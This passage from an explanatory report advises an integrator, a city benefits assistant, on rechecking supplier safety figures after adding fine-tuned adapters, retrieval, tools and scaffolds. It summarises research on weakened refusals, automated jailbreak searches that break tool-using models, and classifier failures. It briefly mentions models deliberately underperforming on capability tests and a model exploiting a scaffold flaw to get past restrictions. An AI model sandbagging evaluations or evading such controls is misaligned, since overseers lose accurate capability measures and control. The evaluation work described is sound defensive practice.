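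Even when the whole system is tested, one attacker's success rate is not an upper limit on another's. The strong classifier let through 3% of attempts by one automated attacker and 19% by another, although the second tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts.

The high correlations in the study don't show that particular pairs of safeguards share a flaw. Two runs of the same attack against the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. On the less cautious model, differences in difficulty between the harmful goals accounted for 71% of the association among the safeguards, excluding the strong classifier.

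So for the city, even the 4% ceiling holds only for an attacker who gives up after one refusal, as in the developer's test. A resident who can write as often as they like might succeed more often.

### False alarms add up

A harmless request gets an answer only if neither safeguard blocks it, so the combined false alarm rate is at most the sum of the two individual rates, as in the section on contracts. If the model refuses 2% of harmless requests and the classifier blocks 3%, the combined rate is 5% when they never block the same request, 4.9% when their errors are independent, and 3% when the classifier blocks everything the model refuses. Overlap between the safeguards' errors lowers the combined false alarm rate but raises the combined miss rate.

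When harmful requests are rare, the classifier can block many harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 requests a year, of which 100 are harmful. Without the classifier, the model complies with 4 harmful requests and refuses about 2,000 harmless ones. The classifier blocks another 1,000 to 3,000 harmless requests. If its conditional miss rate is 51%, it stops about two of the four harmful ones, whereas the city would have expected it to stop nearly all four if it had assumed independence. Whether the classifier is worth using depends on how much damage a harmful request does and how easily a caseworker can override a false alarm.

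Combining safeguards can also cause refusals that none of them causes alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the less cautious model 100 harmless prompts, written as counterparts to the harmful ones. When they tested the seven safeguards separately, at least one caused a refusal on 60 of the prompts. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 prompts that had not been refused in any of the separate tests. Two of the safeguards changed the model's instructions or its input, so the parts no longer behaved as they had when tested separately. The city's classifier only passes or blocks text, so the range of 3% to 5% holds as long as that remains true.

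### How many test cases a low rate needs

If the joint miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence. A test of 1,500 harmful requests with no joint misses therefore supports a joint miss rate of at most about 0.2%, but only for requests like those in the test. With one joint miss, the city would need about 2,400 cases to support the same limit, and with three it would need about 3,900.

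A system that only just meets the limit will usually fail such a test. If the true rate is 0.2%, 1,500 cases will produce three joint misses on average, and the chance of none is only 5%. If the true rate is 0.02%, the chance of none is about 74%.

The cases also have to be independent. If the tester writes 30 versions of each of 50 requests, a safeguard that misses one version will often miss the others. The formula for judges applies here too. If the correlation between versions of the same request is 0.3, the 1,500 cases count as only about 155 independent ones, and a test with no misses can't support an upper limit on the miss rate below 1.9%.

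The city could save work by using the developer's existing test. If the classifier catches all of 60 independent requests that the model complied with, its conditional miss rate is at most about 5% at 95% confidence. Multiplying this by the developer's limit of 4% gives a combined limit of 0.2%. Finding 60 such requests takes about 1,500 attempts at a compliance rate of 4%, but the developer may already have enough. It could give them to an independent evaluator, who would run the classifier on them without showing the requests to the city.

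Testing becomes impractical for very rare failures. Supporting a limit of one in a million on the joint miss rate would take about three million test cases without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify it either. Proving independence for a particular model and classifier would also gain little, because a test large enough to prove it would measure the joint miss rate directly.

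### Accepting or rejecting a combined figure

An integrator that receives a joint miss rate, or calculates one, can check it in this order:

1. **Same requests.** Check that both rates apply to the same kind of request, the same definition of harm and the application's actual conditions. If they don't, reject any combined figure, including the ceiling set by the smaller rate.
2. **Joint test.** Ask whether someone ran both safeguards on the same cases. If the figure is only a product, reject it and use the smaller of the two rates.
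3. **Counts.** Ask for all four outcomes, the number of independent requests and the treatment of referrals to a human. Use the upper 95% limit instead of the measured rate.
4. **Versions and settings.** Compare the model, adapter, classifier and blocking threshold with those in the application. Repeat the test if any of them differ.
5. **Attacker.** Limit the claim to the kind of attacker in the test. If real attackers can retry or study the safeguards, have testers attack the assembled application.
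6. **False alarms.** Add the two false alarm rates unless someone has measured the combined rate on harmless requests, and reject the combination if users can't tolerate the result.

The city's 0.2% fails the first check because the developer tested the model without tools, which can change what a model refuses, and the vendor tested the classifier only on English text. Until the city closes those gaps, it can't claim the 4% ceiling either.

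## Rechecking claims after adding adapters or a retrieval corpus

The developer measured the base model's 4% by sending harmful requests to the original weights, with no other text in the input. The city's adapter changes the weights used to compute every answer, and its search adds paragraphs of benefit rules to the input. If the classifier also checks drafts, it will read text from a model that the classifier's vendor never tested it with.

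Neither supplier mentioned adapters or retrieved text, so neither condition is among the ten assumptions the city wrote down. The signatures won't reveal the problem either. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common kind of adapter, the base model's file can stay as it is. Where the original model uses a matrix of weights W, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices produced by training. Together they typically hold less than 1% as many numbers as the base model. The digest of W still matches the developer's attestation, but W alone no longer determines the answers.

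### Unsafe answers from safe documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds retrieved passages to a model's input. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that most of the models tested were less safe when answering from vetted documents than when answering from memory. According to *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), this was the first demonstration that retrieval can make answers more harmful even when nobody has tampered with the documents.

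An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered first from memory, and then with five paragraphs that a search had found in English Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers. The same classifier and a second model checked whether the paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question, and in 94.7% of cases they did not. These are the shares of unsafe answers for five of the models:

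| Model | No retrieval | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

The first three models give unsafe answers at the same rate without retrieval, but with safe documents two of them do so more than ten times as often as the third. The city therefore can't apply a standard correction to the developer's 4%. Gemma-7B seems to improve, but it refused 22% of harmless questions in a separate test, so its low rate partly reflects difficulty using the documents.

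An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful information that wasn't in the documents, despite being instructed to use only them. The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't prepare models for summarising sources. The city's corpus could cause the first problem if it includes guidance for staff on spotting undeclared income, because the same guidance would help someone hide income.

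Because An and colleagues used a live search, they couldn't control how close the documents came to answering each question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose the documents themselves. They wrote 346 harmful questions with a language model's help, covering 20 kinds of harm, and gave each one to five open models under four conditions:

- no documents
- one document that contains at least part of the answer
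- documents on the same topic that don't contain the answer
- random documents on subjects such as birds and gardens

The next table shows how often the response contained the specific harmful information the question asked for.

| Model | No documents | Answer in document | Same topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
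| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures measure accuracy. Three safety classifiers separately judged each response, which counted as harmful if at least two flagged it. Harm rates were lower than accuracy rates, partly because the classifiers missed some harmful answers and partly because some responses included disclaimers.

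Every model did worst on the harm measure when a document contained the answer. When documents were only on the same topic, Qwen gave harmful responses clearly more often than it did without documents, and Phi slightly more often, but the other three models stayed at about their original rate or fell below it.

The newer study confirms that a safety score measured without retrieval doesn't carry over to an application with it. Its results for Qwen also confirm that a model can give harmful answers that the documents don't contain. But most of the five models, including a close successor of Llama-3-8B, didn't show the increase that An and colleagues found with safe documents.

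The two studies' results may differ because they define safe documents differently. An and colleagues counted documents as unsafe only if both judges flagged them, so some of their "safe" sets may have contained useful fragments. Indira Saravanan and Fraser dropped a question if its same-topic documents gave even part of the answer. The studies also used different model versions, text lengths and judges, so the definitions may not explain the whole difference.

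Random documents produced the safest responses, which suggests that a longer input doesn't weaken refusals by itself. But many of these responses were only statements that the documents lacked the information. Such a refusal can disappear once somebody adds the missing document. When the city tests its assistant, it should separate refusals to help from statements that the documents don't contain the answer, and rerun the prompts in the second group with a passage that does.

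### What a corpus attestation leaves open

A corpus supplier can attest where the documents came from, how it screened them, and that it removed personal data. All of these claims can be true while the assistant gives unsafe answers. Documents from the city's legal department can still help a fraudster, and removing names from the corpus doesn't stop the model from disclosing a name it read in a case record.

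Screening documents helps, since unsafe documents led to far more unsafe answers in both studies. But it would have made little difference to the overall rate for Llama-3-8B, which gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of questions with retrieval. Replacing every unsafe set of documents with one that had the same effect as the safe sets would have lowered that rate only to 7.9%.

The application needs a different claim, that this model answers safely when it receives passages from this corpus. Only somebody who has both can test that. The result also depends on which passages the search returns, so adding documents on a new subject should be a *recheck trigger*, a change or observation that withdraws reliance on an attested claim until somebody has tested it again. (Retrieved text can also contain hidden instructions, which the section on interaction hazards covers.)

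### How harmless training weakens refusals

Training an adapter adjusts its weights until the model reproduces the answers in the training data. If the data contains only eligibility decisions, it has no examples of refusing harmful requests, so training doesn't penalise the model for losing its refusals. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe one account of this loss, in which refusal depends on a small part of the model's weights that training for a broad new task can overwrite. They note that this account is contested because other researchers found that changes affecting safety can't be separated so neatly from those affecting ability.

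In 2023, Qi and co-authors showed that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on ordinary instructions with no harmful examples made a leading model comply with harmful requests more often. Seth and colleagues treat this as the first such result and cite later work that found the effect in several families of open models.

Newer measurements show that the effect varies widely. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained LoRA adapters for four models on harmless questions and then asked each adapted model 1,840 harmful ones. For each combination they kept the adapter that did best at its task, as a practitioner probably would. Llama Guard 3 judged these shares of the answers harmful:

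| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School maths | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Yes/no reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |

The rate rose in eleven of the sixteen cases and fell in the other five. The two largest increases are unreliable, because those models had learned to reply with single letters and often answered even harmful questions that way. Llama Guard 3 flagged many of these meaningless replies as harmful.

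Whether a model appears safer after further training also depends on the test. After training on school maths, Llama 8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. The city therefore has to use the developer's own test, or ask the developer to run it, to make a meaningful comparison with the 4%.

Specialist models are closer to the city's case, since the city's adapter teaches the vocabulary and layout of eligibility decisions. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, two medical models scored lower than the general models they came from. The smaller model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50, and the larger one's fell from 6.40 to 4.85. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), one family of medical models was consistently safer than its general counterparts,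 while three other families were less safe.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had published. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points lower for safety than that model. One of the eight is the version from before instruction training, not a fine-tuned copy. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and individual results range from 6 points safer to 14 points less safe. Han and Takahashi deliberately included some unsafe variants, so the average doesn't predict what an ordinary adapter will do. They found no average loss of safety among four Qwen models.

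### Keeping refusals intact

Several methods limit the damage. *GuardSpace*, from *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), restricts training so that the adapter has little effect on how the model processes harmful inputs. Across three training tasks, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time with GuardSpace, about the same as the original model, compared with 8.1% for the best competing method. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also preserved refusals much better than plain LoRA when the training data was school maths.

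Adding an adapter does not always weaken a model's safety. In tests reported by *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), harmless training with plain LoRA raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. SaLoRA, a method designed to preserve safety, raised it to 99%.

An integrator that receives a finished adapter can use SafeLoRA, which needs no further training. SafeLoRA compares the adapter's changes with the difference between the model's weights before and after safety training. If a change points in a very different direction, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that aligns with that difference. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied SafeLoRA to Llama 8B trained on school maths, the share of harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 2.5%, but maths accuracy fell from 68% to 50%. A milder setting gave 3.2% harmful answers and kept accuracy at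 68%. For Qwen 8B trained on science questions, both settings increased the share of harmful answers.

Han and Takahashi strengthen refusals by adding a second small set of weights extracted from the original model. This addition raised the Llama group's safety score by about 8.5 points with little change in needless refusals or general ability, though the trade-offs were sharper for Qwen. The repair also changes the weights, so the city would have to test it together with its own adapter. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) shows that merging adapters that are harmless on their own can also remove the model's refusals.

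Seth and colleagues note that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure its effect on safety. The city's adapter works only with this base model, so the adapter's supplier already has both. The city could ask the supplier to run the developer's test on the two together and sign the result. That would be more useful than the training record the city has now.

A single run may not be enough to recheck a claim. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends repeating the training, answer generation and judging, and varying the settings available to users. The city can't retrain a supplier's adapter, but it can do the rest.

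### When the classifier reads different text

A classifier's miss rate is an average over the texts in its test. Suppose the city's classifier misses 2% of harmful drafts in everyday language and 32% of those in the formal style of an official decision. If a tenth of the base model's harmful drafts are formal, the overall miss rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%

Suppose the adapter makes half of them formal. The overall rate then becomes 17%, even though the classifier is unchanged and its vendor measured it correctly.

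*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined nine real classifiers and found that they had limited robustness to the outputs of different types of model. The single-letter replies above are an extreme case, in which a classifier that works on ordinary answers failed on an adapted model's answers. The city should therefore have people read a sample of the drafts, especially if it uses another classifier as the judge in its own tests.

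Retrieved passages can change the classifier's verdicts if the scaffold shows them to it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five Wikipedia passages. On average, the passages changed the verdict on 10.9% of questions, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the classifiers judged answers instead, 8.4% of verdicts changed, and the rate depended on which model had written the answer.

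On harmless questions, most changes corrected a wrong verdict. The passages seem to push classifiers towards a verdict of "safe", which reduces false alarms but makes them miss some harmful requests. Telling the classifier to ignore the passages helped only slightly. The city's assistant already avoids this problem for incoming questions by running the classifier before the search.

Some safety classifiers read a model's internal numerical representation of a text instead of the text itself. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, found that very small artificial changes to these numbers reduced such classifiers from 85% to 50% on a scale where 50% is chance. They didn't test real adapters, but an integrator who attaches one should retest this kind of classifier before continuing to use it. The city's classifier reads plain text, so this weakness doesn't apply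 to it.

### The city's retests

For each rate that the adapter or corpus might have changed, the city can use the formula from the section on error rates to calculate the smallest test that could restore support for the developer's limit. If the model complies with none of 74 independent harmful requests, the test supports the developer's limit of 4% at 95% confidence. Seven or more failures would be strong evidence against the limit, because a true rate of 4% would produce that many only about 3% of the time. The same threshold works for the other rates below, each with its own number of cases.

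One to six failures would be inconclusive, and the city would need a larger test. An inconclusive result is the most likely outcome even if the true failure rate is only 2%.

The city should run the harmful requests through the adapted model with the passages its search returns. If too many succeed, the city can rerun them without the passages and then without the adapter to find the cause. Testing the classifier on drafts takes more work, because the city first has to collect 59 harmful drafts from a model that refuses most harmful requests.

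The tests below keep the tools disconnected, so they restore the rates only for the adapter and corpus.

| Attested claim | Does the adapter or corpus disturb it? | Smallest test that would restore reliance | Result that would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model complies with at most 4% of harmful requests | Yes, both | 74 harmful requests with retrieved passages; no compliance | 7 or more compliances |
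| Base model refuses at most 2% of harmless requests | Yes, both | 149 harmless requests with retrieved passages; no refusals | 7 or more refusals |
| Adapter comes from the training run and data on record | No | None; check the digest | Digest doesn't match |
| Classifier misses at most 5% of harmful texts: incoming questions | No, if it never sees the passages | None; confirm what the scaffold sends it | Passages reach the classifier |
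| Classifier misses at most 5% of harmful texts: drafts | Yes, the adapter; also the corpus, through the drafts' content | 59 harmful drafts from the adapted model with passages; no misses | 7 or more misses |
| Classifier blocks at most 3% of harmless texts: drafts | Yes, for the same reasons | 99 harmless drafts from the adapted model with passages; none blocked | 7 or more blocked |
| At least 98% of corpus statements match the published rules | No, but the claim doesn't cover the assistant's answers | None until the rules or documents change; then 149 sampled statements with no errors | 7 or more errors |
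| Payment tool pays the stated amount once, to the account on file | No | None; confirm the tool's version | A wrong or repeated payment |

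## Rechecking refusal and inability claims after adding tools and scaffolds

So far, the city has run its retests with its four tools disconnected. Once the city connects them, a harmful request can lead to a payment or a changed bank account as well as harmful text, and the scaffold may call the model many times before anyone sees a result. Two kinds of safety claim then need rechecking. A *refusal claim*, such as the developer's 4%, describes what a model does when someone asks for something harmful. An *inability claim* is a claim that a model can't do a dangerous task even when testers have fully drawn out its abilities. Tools can weaken a model's refusals or make it more capable, and either can happen without the other, so the city has to recheck the two claims separately.

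### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in chat also refuse it when they have tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: an ordinary chat message, one where the model had five tools for that field, and one with the same tools plus the kind of pressure people use to get around safety training.

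The tools included ones for wiring money, retrieving patient records and changing a student's grade. A program checked every call against 20 forbidden actions, one for each tool. For example, it flagged calls that lacked a required approval number or asked for protected health data.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Of those, unsafe call with tools and pressure |
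|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen refused about 289 of its 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and an ordinary prompt, it made an unsafe tool call on about 150 of those 289. Llama refused almost the same share in chat but had less than half Qwen's rate of unsafe calls, so a chat refusal rate is a poor guide to how a model will act with tools.

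Command R's 10% rate looks better than it is because it partly reflects how seldom the model used its tools. The model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used its tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

The models have 7 to 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 and 2025, so they are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The test covered only a single response to each request, with no memory or planning, and the tool calls were not executed. The versions that included tools also referred to specific tools by name, so the wording changed along with the tools, and Gupta and colleagues can't say how much each contributed.

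The city therefore can't apply these percentages to its own model, but they show how large the effect could be. At a compliance rate of 4%, the model complies with 40 of 1,000 harmful requests in chat and refuses 960. If 10% of those refusals turned into unsafe calls, there would be 96, more than twice the number of requests it complied with in chat. At 52%, there would be about 500.

### The effect of merely showing a model its tools

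Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, added the changes one at a time. They gave eight open models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test set that supplies the tools each task needs. The models have 8 to 70 billion parameters, and some are more recent than Gupta's. These are the refusal rates for five of them:

| Model | Chat | Told it is an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to use the tools |
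|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |

Telling a model that it was an agent had no consistent effect on refusal. But when the tools became visible, refusal fell in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points compared with chat, even though the models were still instructed to answer in words. It fell further when they were instructed to act.

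Connecting a tool should therefore trigger a recheck, even for requests that only need a written answer. When a caseworker asks the city's model for a draft letter, the payment tool is still in the model's input. The scaffold could leave that tool out until a caseworker starts a payment, but the city would have to test whether this restores the refusals.

Some of the gap in refusal between chat and tool use could come from the scoring, because Rodríguez and colleagues looked for calls to the relevant tools when tools were present but used another model to judge the chat answers. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning where possible, and a model that reasons before acting might refuse more or less often. The gap doesn't seem limited to small models, though, since they cite earlier studies that found weaker refusal with tools in leading models too.

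Both teams also examined the models' internal activity for an explanation. Rodríguez and colleagues found that when a model has tools, this activity still largely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model needs a stronger internal signal of harm before it refuses.

Gupta and colleagues found that the internal signal associated with refusal weakened in four of their five models when tools were present. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% in the other models. In most of the prevented cases, the model called no tool at all. Strengthening the signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed much of the useful tool use or garbled the output, so integrators don't yet have a simple repair of this kind.

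Safety instructions help more, but their effect varies by model. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each request), the share of chat refusals that became unsafe tool calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. A prompt that encouraged tool use raised the share from 25% to 49% for Mistral. Because the city writes its own system prompt, a supplier's test with a different one isn't enough to establish how the model will behave in the city's system.

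Refusals also seem easier to break when tools are present. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused both with tools and in chat, then ran an automated search for extra text that would make it comply. Within 40 steps, the search broke all of the tested refusals by Llama-3.1-70B with tools and none of its refusals in chat. Refusals were easier to break with tools in all seven models they attacked. This result is relevant to the city's open assumption that an attacker tries only once.

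### Why average safety scores can barely move

A much larger study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), seems to point the other way. It collected 60,112 scored answers from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, in the versions available in February 2026. The questions came from four safety tests, of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. Direct answers were safe 75.9% of the time.

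| Scaffold | How it works | Change in average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and may use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers | −7.3 points |

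Gringras had decided in advance to treat changes of less than 2 points as negligible, and the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds both met that standard.

Scaffold effects varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average change would have been a very poor estimate for either model.

Question format mattered more than the ReAct or multi-agent scaffold. In a separate experiment with matched questions, models gave non-sycophantic answers 34% of the time when choosing from a list and 53% when answering in their own words. Scores for bias and truthfulness were also higher when models used their own words, by about 5 and 6 points. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps include differences in scoring.

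Format also explains part of the map-reduce result. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras examined 423 of these partial questions and found signs of the options in only 8. Putting the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the lost points for four models, but none for Llama 4. The scaffold had partly changed the question, so some of the 7.3-point loss may not reflect a less safe model.

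Gringras's small average changes are compatible with the large losses of refusal in the other two studies, because the studies measure different things. Gringras measured only the models' answers, not their actions. His ReAct scaffold offered three harmless tools, while Gupta's models could wire money.

Also, only 125 of his 2,617 test questions (about 5%) are harmful requests that a model should refuse. If a scaffold lowered refusal on those questions by 40 points and changed nothing else, the average score would fall by only about 2 points. With Llama 4 under map-reduce, refusal of unsafe requests did fall, from 94% to 83%, while the average score across the four tests rose by 0.9 points.

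Gringras also tested leading models from six developers, whereas the refusal studies tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters, which could explain some of the difference. He built most of the study's software with Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, and he asks for an independent team to repeat the study. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points.

The result gives the city some reason to expect that a simple loop with harmless tools won't greatly change a model's truthfulness or bias, but it doesn't justify keeping the 4% figure after the city connects a payment tool.

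### Retesting refusals by counting actions

The city can connect the assistant to copies of its four tools that record each call without carrying it out. It would then send harmful requests through the whole assistant, including its own system prompt and retrieved passages, and count a failure whenever the assistant writes something harmful or makes a forbidden call. As in the chat retest, 74 independent requests with no failures would support a 4% limit on the failure rate.

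The city has to decide beforehand which calls are forbidden. Its list might include a payment without a caseworker's recorded approval, a change of bank details that the resident never confirmed, and an e-mail containing another household's record. A program can check all three if the test cases record the approvals, confirmations and household numbers.

Such rules make mistakes too. Gupta's flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs, which would use up much of a 4% limit, so somebody should read every flagged call before counting it. The city should also record how often the assistant makes the correct tool call on harmless requests, because an assistant that never acts would pass a test that counted only unsafe calls. Command R almost never acted.

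If the assistant fails, the city can use the tools themselves to enforce many of the rules in Gupta's test, which isn't possible in chat. For example, the payment tool would require a caseworker's approval.

### How an inability argument works

A developer's inability claim doesn't depend on refusals. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the argument that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried.

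Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for cyberattacks. In simplified form, it has five steps:

1. The developer lists *risk models*, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer tests at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
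2. It picks *proxy tasks*, safe exercises on which success goes along with the dangerous ability. Security specialists often use "capture the flag" challenges, where the solver has to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.
3. It sets a threshold by finding out how well people of different skill levels do on these tasks. The claim fails if the model lets the non-expert perform as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity.
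4. It tests the model with thorough *elicitation*, the work of drawing out a model's abilities. Testers improve the prompts, add tools and scaffolds, and train the model further on similar tasks. For the most demanding risk models, they continue until more effort brings little improvement.
5. It leaves a margin by setting the threshold low enough that somewhat better performance after release still wouldn't be dangerous.

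Goemans and colleagues also list what could defeat the argument. Testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on. Attackers might have better training data or secret scaffolds. A model might underperform on purpose, which the paper considered very unlikely for the models of 2024. Nobody can test for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline.

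An inability claim that meets this standard should still hold after most integrations, because the testers have already given the model tools and scaffolds at least as good as a typical customer's. The integrator has to establish whether the testers' elicitation was at least as strong as its own application's. A refusal rate measured in chat may not hold after integration, because the model was tested without those tools and scaffolds.

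The integrator also has to check whether the developer still makes the inability claim. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on inability arguments, stated or implied, for their systems at the time. Models have improved since then, so an integrator in late 2026 needs to look up the claim for each danger and for the exact model version it uses. The developer may have replaced inability with safeguards on its own servers, such as account monitoring, which a customer who downloads the weights doesn't get.

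### The premise each addition can break

Suppose the developer of the city's base model does claim that the model is unable to find and exploit software flaws. In this invented attestation, the model solves at most 12% of the practice tasks, allowing for sampling error, which is below the threshold of 30%. The testers let the model run code but gave it one attempt at each task.

This matters to the city because its scaffold lets the model use the bank-details tool only through permitted calls, and a model that could find a flaw in the scaffold might get around that restriction.

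| What the integrator adds | Premise that can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The testers gave the model tools at least as useful | A tool that runs code lets the model write more tools |
| Memory | The testers let the model keep what it learned | Notes from a failed attempt guide the next one |
| Retries | The testers allowed as many attempts | The scaffold repeats a task until something works |
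| A second model | The testers covered what the models can do together | One model plans the work, and another carries out steps that the first would get wrong |
| A new system to act on | The risk models include the harm in question | Two permitted tool calls divert a resident's benefits |

The last row shows a limit on what this attestation can assure the city. Two of the city's own tools can together divert benefits without any hacking, as the section on system properties explained, so even a sound claim about hacking doesn't rule out this harm.

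The effect of retries depends on how the 12% arises. If the model always solves the same 12% of tasks and always fails the rest, more attempts add nothing. If it has a 12% chance on every task and each attempt is independent, the share it solves within k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.12)ᵏ

This gives 23% for two attempts, 32% for three and 47% for five. Differences in difficulty between tasks can only lower these figures. The developer's margin therefore covers two attempts, since even the worst case stays below 30%, but not three.

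The formula also assumes that every attempt starts from scratch. If the scaffold gives the model feedback on failed attempts, later attempts may be more likely to succeed, and the figures are no longer upper limits.

### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that show how much a scaffold can change a measured ability. The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people.

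ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two *harnesses*, or scaffolds used in testing. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of losing them.

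| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%. They come from different effort settings, but the gap is nearly as large when both are measured at maximum effort.

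Suppose a developer had wanted to show that Astra couldn't play these games and had set the threshold at 50%. Astra would have scored 17.5% in a test with the Standard harness at low effort, an apparently comfortable margin of more than 30 points. A customer using the same model at the same effort with the other harness would have got 98%.

A spending limit wouldn't have kept the claim valid either, because the Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting. An integrator can't assume that its application is less capable than the developer's test setup just because it costs less to run.

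In July, OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra also show this effect.

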